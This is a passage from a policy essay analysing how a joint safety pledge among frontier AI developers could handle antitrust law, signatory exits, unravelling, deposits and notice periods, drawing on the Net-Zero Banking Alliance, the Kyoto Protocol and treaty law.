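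The treaty allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided it imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition. Companies could ask the Commission for an individual exemption on these grounds until it abolished them in 2004, as Constantin notes. They must now judge for themselves whether they qualify. The Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but its only soft safe harbor for standards agreed among competitors is for sustainability standards.

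European judges have been somewhat more open than American ones to public-interest arguments. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it protected the proper practice of law. But the court said in 2023 that this reasoning doesn't apply to an agreement whose object is to restrict competition, and a regulator could easily describe a joint pause that way.

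### The charge of collusion

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Suspicion is reasonable because the companies asking are among the richest in the industry, a slowdown could save them billions of dollars, and an exemption might outlast the danger that justified it.

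Anthropic's history is some evidence that the request is not only a ruse. In 2024, when it was a much smaller company, it was already asking regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. But it was asking for guidance, which is much less than permission to slow down together. Ferguson's complaint is also weaker than it sounds, because a developer can consistently prefer a law that binds everyone and want an exemption in case Congress never passes one.

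Karpf makes a broader charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but says the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. An assurance contract would address the concern about revision, because no signatory could change the terms alone. But Karpf's objection about who benefits would remain if the contract imposed a speed limit that preserved the leader's advantage.

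Felstead agrees that AI companies should not get a general antitrust exemption, and wants conditions that stop a safety agreement from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could exempt only the specific acts listed in a published pledge, leave agreements about prices and customers fully subject to antitrust law, and require the companies to let new companies join on equal terms. If prices rose sharply during the pause, regulators would have reason to investigate.

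Critics and supporters also disagree about whether competition makes AI safer. The EU's antitrust chief says it reduces the risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*), while Gan's model of racing labs implies that it can greatly increase the risk. Both could be right, because competing for customers rewards reliable products, while racing to build the most advanced AI rewards haste. An exemption that covered only the pace of training would leave competition for customers largely intact.

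## What happens when a signatory leaves

A developer that has signed a pledge may later want to leave, for example because a new chief executive doubts the danger, a rival outside the pledge is catching up, or a government objects. The threshold determines only when the pledge begins, so the contract needs a separate rule for whether the pledge continues after a signatory leaves.

### How many must stay

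Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty doesn't end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless the treaty says otherwise. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), for example, needed twenty countries to take effect and lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than sixteen. The Vienna Convention applies only to states, so developers would have to write a rule into their contract or leave a court to infer what they intended.

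A developer has much more reason to leave if the pledge survives its departure than if the departure dissolves it. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, a developer gains $10 billion inside an active pledge and $40 billion outside it. Leaving therefore gains the developer another $30 billion if the pledge survives, but loses it the original $10 billion if one departure dissolves the pledge and returns everyone to the status quo.

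Ending the pledge when any signatory leaves therefore deters exits in the same way that a unanimity rule deters free riding, but it is just as fragile, because one accident or bankruptcy would end the pledge for everyone. Suppose each of five signatories has an independent 5 percent chance per year of dropping out for reasons unrelated to the pledge. The chance that at least one leaves in a given year is about 23 percent. If the pledge can survive one departure but not two, the chance that it ends that year is about 2 percent.

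| Rule for five signatories | First to leave | Second to leave | Chance that accidents end the pledge within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge survives every exit | Gains $30 billion | Gains $30 billion | None |
| Pledge ends after one exit | Loses $10 billion | – | 23% |
| Pledge ends after two exits | Gains $30 billion | Loses $10 billion | 2% |

The table keeps the two payoffs fixed, although in reality both would shrink as more developers left.

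The last row also shows why signatories beyond the threshold weaken the dissolution rule. If the pledge needs four members and has five, one can leave without ending it. Leaving first is worth $30 billion, so each developer has a reason to leave before the others do. The Genocide Convention has more than 150 parties, so its minimum of sixteen gives no individual country a reason to stay.

A contract could avoid having more signatories than it needs by raising the minimum each time a company joins, but then a single involuntary departure would again end the pledge. It could also count only voluntary departures, though a company might try to make a voluntary exit look forced.

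The threat to dissolve the pledge if a lab leaves may not be credible. In Gan's model of three racing labs, if one leaves and the other two keep to the common rule, those two are each worth about 175, compared with 100 if all three race. They would therefore do better to sign a new pledge than to go back to racing. A lab that expected this would ignore the dissolution clause and leave.

### How one exit leads to another

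Unravelling is a chain of exits in which each departure causes the next. It can happen even when most signatories would have been content to stay.

Suppose five developers are keeping a pledge that stays in force when a signatory leaves. The first can tolerate no rivals outside the pledge, the second can tolerate one, the third two and the fourth three. Then the fifth leaves.

1. One rival is now outside, so the developer that tolerates none leaves.
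2. Two are outside, so the developer that tolerates one leaves.
3. Three are outside, so the developer that tolerates two leaves.
4. Four are outside, so the developer that tolerates three leaves, and nobody is left.

If the least tolerant developer could accept one rival outside the pledge instead of none, the chain of departures would stop after the first. The pledge would keep four members instead of losing all five, even though the average tolerance of those four would rise only from 1.5 to 1.75. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same sensitivity in a crowd where each person joins a riot once enough others have. Changing one person's threshold could reduce a riot of 100 people to one person breaking a window.

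An organizer should therefore pay most attention to the signatory closest to leaving. Making the most patient developer more patient would achieve almost nothing, since it would end up alone in the pledge. Even the improved group is safe only if developers leave one at a time. If the fifth developer and the one that tolerates three left in the same week, two rivals would be outside, so both developers that tolerate one would leave, and the last would follow.

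A company may also leave before the number of rivals outside the pledge reaches its limit. A company that would tolerate three rivals outside has no reason to stay if it expects all the others to leave. MIRI describes a similar danger among countries. If one country rushes to build superintelligence and the others doubt they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and race too.

### The banks that left

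The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary pact backed by the United Nations, recently lost its members in waves. Members originally committed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, set interim targets and report on their progress, according to Argus Media. The alliance started in 2021 with 43 banks. By October 2024 it had 144, which held $74 trillion, or 41 percent of the world's banking assets, according to the research institute IEEFA.

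| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves on December 6, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase and Canada's six largest banks leave |
| April 2025 | The alliance drops its requirement that targets aim strictly for 1.5°C of warming |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| August 27, 2025 | The alliance pauses its work while members vote on ending membership |
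| October 3, 2025 | The alliance closes |

The first wave of exits may have had a common cause, rather than each exit prompting the next. Republican politicians, many of them state attorneys general, had accused members of possible antitrust violations, and the pressure grew after Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024. The Khaleej Times reported that the banks mostly avoided giving a direct reason for leaving and that none cited the political pressure. A single political threat to every large American bank could have led several to leave within a month even if none was influenced by the others. The same could happen to American AI developers, so the earlier assumption that accidents are independent is optimistic.

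The later exits look more like unravelling. Barclays said that because most of the global banks had left, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition" (Banking Dive). Bank executives in the EU had valued the alliance partly for the access it gave them to other banks, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and each departure made that access less useful. HSBC also pointed out that many of its global peers had left (*Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, 2025). But a bank that already wanted to leave could have used its rivals' exits as an excuse. UBS (2025) attributed its departure to an annual review of its memberships.

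Share prices offer some independent evidence. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that, on average, the share prices of those that left did not change significantly. On several exit dates, however, the shares of banks that remained did worse than expected. The researchers conclude that investors saw staying as more costly once the alliance had begun to lose credibility. This is consistent with the unravelling model's assumption, though investors' opinions don't show why any particular bank left.

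Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by about 2 percent on average when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect. They interpret this as a sign that investors took the commitments seriously at first but later stopped doing so. For an AI company worth $1.3 trillion, a 2 percent fall would be $26 billion, although investors might view an AI pledge quite differently.

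The alliance tried to keep its members by loosening its rules. It had adjusted them to suit the largest banks, most recently in 2024. In January 2025 Patrick McCully, an analyst at the campaign group Reclaim Finance, hoped that the American exits would let the remaining banks agree on stricter rules. Instead, the alliance loosened its main target in April, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left anyway. Looser rules make staying easier, but they also reduce how much members benefit from each other's restraint, and they can drive away members that joined because the rules were strict.

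After five of the six largest American banks had left, the alliance still had 142 members, only two fewer than in October, but its members' total assets had fallen from $74 trillion to $64 trillion. Counting members would have given almost no warning of that loss. A rule for continuing an AI pledge should therefore count signatories' computing power, because four small signatories can't make up for the loss of the largest.

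Sometimes a single large departure is enough to halt a group's work. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a climate group for investment companies, suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, according to ESG Dive (2025).

The banks faced little penalty for leaving. JPMorgan left by email, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, Stegeman (2025) argues that voluntary promises collapse once they threaten short-term profits, and calls for binding rules. Stegeman is the chief economist of Triodos, a Dutch bank that had itself left the alliance. The alliance's history supports his view of promises that carry no penalty for leaving, but it doesn't show what would happen under a contract that does.

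### Canada's exit from Kyoto

A notice period doesn't necessarily penalize a signatory for leaving. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2011 its emissions were well above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mainly to buy emission credits from other countries, and that the treaty could not work without the United States and China.

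The Kyoto Protocol required a year's notice to withdraw. Canada's withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, about two weeks before the period covered by its target ended, so it never had to make up the shortfall. No other country formally withdrew, but Japan and Russia had already said they would not accept targets for the next period, so the treaty continued with targets that covered less of the world's emissions.

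If auditors checked a pledge only at the end, a developer could use the same tactic by exceeding the limit, giving notice, and leaving before the final report. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty ends a country's future duties but doesn't cancel obligations that have already arisen. An AI pledge should include a similar rule and measure compliance every month, so that a company can't escape responsibility for a breach by leaving. Evaluators should also keep their access until they have finished checking the company's last month in the pledge.

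### Notice and matching exits

The Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice to leave a treaty that allows withdrawal but has no exit clause. A year is a long time in AI development, and few companies would agree to stay bound that long while an outsider overtook them. A shorter notice period would be easier to accept, but if it were shorter than the duty itself, a company could leave before the duty ended. Under the hypothetical 60-day wait, a company with a 30-day notice period could finish a model, give notice the same day, and use the model to build its successor 30 days early. The contract could prevent this by keeping the full wait in force for every model finished before the exit.

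A notice period also reduces the profit from leaving. Suppose the pledge lasts a year and the $30 billion gain from leaving builds up evenly over that time. A signatory that gave three months' notice at the start would gain $22.5 billion instead.

The contract could go further and let every other signatory leave on the same day as the first. If all of them did, the developer that gave notice would get no head start and would lose the remaining nine months of its joint gain, worth $7.5 billion. Each company could also choose to stay, so one departure would not automatically end the pledge. But the first company might still expect the others to stay, and letting them leave with it could start the kind of chain of departures that the clause was supposed to deter.

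A notice period gives companies time to change their minds. Under the Vienna Convention, a country can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. North Korea showed how a party can abuse this. In 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it expired. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it had only one day of notice left. An AI pledge should require a company that revokes its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

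### How large a deposit must be

Each developer could pay a deposit when the pledge activates and forfeit it by leaving early. To deter an exit, the deposit must be at least as large as the expected gain from leaving:

*deposit ≥ (chance that the pledge survives the exit × outsider's gain) − joint gain*

The deposit must be $30 billion if the pledge is certain to survive, but $10 billion is enough if it has an even chance of surviving. If the chance is 25 percent or less, a developer has nothing to gain by leaving, so the contract needs no deposit.

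Few companies could easily set aside $30 billion. That is more than a third of what Anthropic raised in its record share sale, and almost three times what OpenAI raised in November. The escrow agent could return the deposit in stages, because the gain from leaving shrinks as the pledge nears its end. With three months of the year remaining, $7.5 billion would be enough. But if AI progress speeds up, the last months may be the most profitable time to leave, and the deposit would have to stay large. A company might forfeit almost any deposit if it believed a short head start would win the race.

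The remaining signatories could share the deposit that a departing company forfeits. With a $30 billion deposit, each of the other four would receive $7.5 billion for staying, which would make them more willing to tolerate a rival outside the pledge and help stop a chain of departures. It would also give them a motive to drive a struggling member out. Paying the money to a safety research fund instead would remove that motive but do less to keep the others in.

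The legal form of an exit fee also affects whether courts will enforce it. The English rule against penalties applies to payments for breaking a contract, so a fee for using a contractual right to leave would probably avoid it. American courts may disregard what the contract calls the fee and ask whether it is really a punishment.

### Time to repair a pledge

The contract could keep the pledge in force for a grace period after a member leaves, while the others try to bring the company back or find a replacement. The departing company would profit from their restraint in the meantime, so the grace period has to be short. Staying in a one-year pledge is worth $10 billion, and being outside while the others keep to it is worth about $3.3 billion a month. A developer that left at the start would therefore come out ahead if the others held back for just over three months. With these figures,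 the grace period must be less than a quarter of the time the pledge has left.

Suspension is a more cautious option. It releases signatories from their duties for a fixed time and restores them if enough members return. The Vienna Convention similarly lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach if they all agree. A single party can suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

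Suspending an AI pledge completely would be risky, since each company could start a large training run and then refuse to stop it. The contract could instead release the other signatories only from the commitments the departing company has stopped keeping. If that company had dropped the 60-day wait but still admitted evaluators, the others could drop the wait too but would still have to admit evaluators.

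A replacement can restore a pledge only if its computing power is comparable to that of the developer that left. In the earlier hypothetical group, a newcomer could plausibly replace the developer with 8 percent of the total, but probably not the one with 35 percent. The drawback of easy replacement is that it requires a larger deposit, because it makes the pledge more likely to survive an exit. Raising the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent would raise the necessary deposit from zero to $10 billion.

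### When the door is closed

Some agreements restrict when a member can leave. The National Popular Vote compact is an agreement among US states to give their presidential electors to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. It applies to an election only if, on July 20 of that year, its members together hold a majority of the electoral votes. A state can withdraw, but a withdrawal during the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified to take office. Without this delay, a state could leave after seeing which candidate the compact would help. The compact has never been in force, so nobody has tested whether a state legislature would respect the delay.

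The Genocide Convention uses longer fixed periods. It first bound its members for ten years and now renews every five. A country that wants to leave must give notice at least six months before the current period ends.

An AI pledge could run in six-month terms, with an audit of its membership at the start of each term and no exits until the end. This would prevent one departure from setting off others during a term. The pledge could still unravel at renewal, when each developer would have to guess whether the others would continue. The organizer could make each renewal a new assurance contract, possibly with a refund bonus.

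A rule against leaving is only as effective as its enforcement. MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore require a departing country to help put its clusters of AI chips out of use over 12 months, and the other members could still act against it if it later raced toward superintelligence. Companies have no such power over each other, and a company that had to give up its chips to leave would not sign. Companies could instead agree that a departing signatory would keep outside evaluators for a year, so that the others would know how fast its AI was advancing.

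### Clauses triggered by a rival

Some developers' safety policies already include provisions for a rival's bad behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach, so the clause apparently remains in force.

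Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a similar exception. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause, and the strictest duties in its policy now apply only while competitors meet a condition.

| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the developer may then do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk and remain more protective |
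| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One competitor with a highly capable model can't make a strong case for safety | Disregard its duty to match careful competitors | It would "strongly consider" pausing anyway |

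Other developers have left themselves similar room. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under its policy, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If that phrase is read literally, a rival's release could weaken Meta's duty without any change to the policy, because Meta's model would no longer be the only one that enables the outcome.

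A good argument for such clauses is that one company's refusal to release a dangerous system may prevent little harm if a similar system is already available to everyone. A developer that publishes the exception beforehand is also more honest than one that drops its safeguards without having said it might.

In the unravelling model, though, these developers keep their safeguards only if no rivals, or almost none, are careless. Suppose most companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and one careless company releases a model that scores 2. A second company lowers its safeguards to 3, which is still more protective than the first. The others can now point to two weaker rivals and do the same. All of them could end up close to the worst company's level without breaking their own policies.

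Each developer also judges for itself whether the condition holds. A joint contract could give that decision to an arbitrator, release signatories only from the safeguard that the rival ignored, and restore the duty once the rival fixed the problem. That would keep the useful part of the exception while making it harder for one company to set off a wider abandonment of safeguards.

Even without such clauses, a developer can usually change its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Eight of the policies set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for updates.

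### Leaving without giving notice

A developer can get most of the benefits of leaving without formally leaving, most simply by breaking the pledge in secret. A strict dissolution rule makes secret cheating more attractive. In the running example, a developer that left openly would lose $10 billion, while one that cheated undetected would gain an extra $30 billion. Even if getting caught would end the pledge before the developer had earned anything from cheating, cheating would pay unless the chance of getting caught was above 75 percent.

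The contract should penalize a company less for leaving openly than for breaching the pledge in secret. For example, a company that gives proper notice could forfeit half its deposit, and one that an arbitrator finds in breach could forfeit all of it. A company found in breach should also no longer count as a member. Otherwise, the pledge could appear to have five signatories when only three are keeping it.

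If a proven breach would end the pledge, the other signatories might prefer not to report one, because each would lose $10 billion. A company that suspected a small violation might say nothing, but a company that wanted to leave the pledge might exaggerate a rival's violation. Requiring evaluators to report breaches would help with both problems.

Changing a definition can have much the same effect as leaving. Anthropic's policy limits two of its three commitments about competitors to "highly capable" models, a term tied to how far AI has automated or accelerated AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the acceleration test, even if Anthropic estimated that AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement,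 which has been hard to define. But the narrower test could also delay the start of those two commitments.

A company may revise a safety commitment without trying to escape it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. An outsider could reasonably see the change as either an improvement or a weaker duty. In a joint pledge, no company should be able to settle that question for itself. Changes to definitions could require approval from the other signatories and an independent arbitrator, because without the arbitrator all the developers could agree to weaken the pledge.

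A pledge can also lose its effect when a signatory restructures. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of the AI company Inflection and most of its staff, and licensed its models, without buying the company. If Inflection had signed a pledge and Microsoft had not, the pledge would still have bound Inflection but not the people who had built its models. A pledge should therefore require a signatory to get the other company to sign the pledge before it sells that company its frontier business, licenses its best models to a competitor, or transfers most of its research team.

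If two signatories merge, the number of members falls even though nobody has stopped complying, so a contract that needs four members could end because two of its four merged. Counting members' share of computing power instead avoids this, because the merged company keeps both shares. The contract may be of little help if a signatory goes bankrupt, because American law usually lets a bankrupt company reject an ongoing contract and leaves the other parties with a claim for money it may not have. A deposit already in escrow would protect them better, but it would not stop a buyer from acquiring the bankrupt company's models and resuming work on them.
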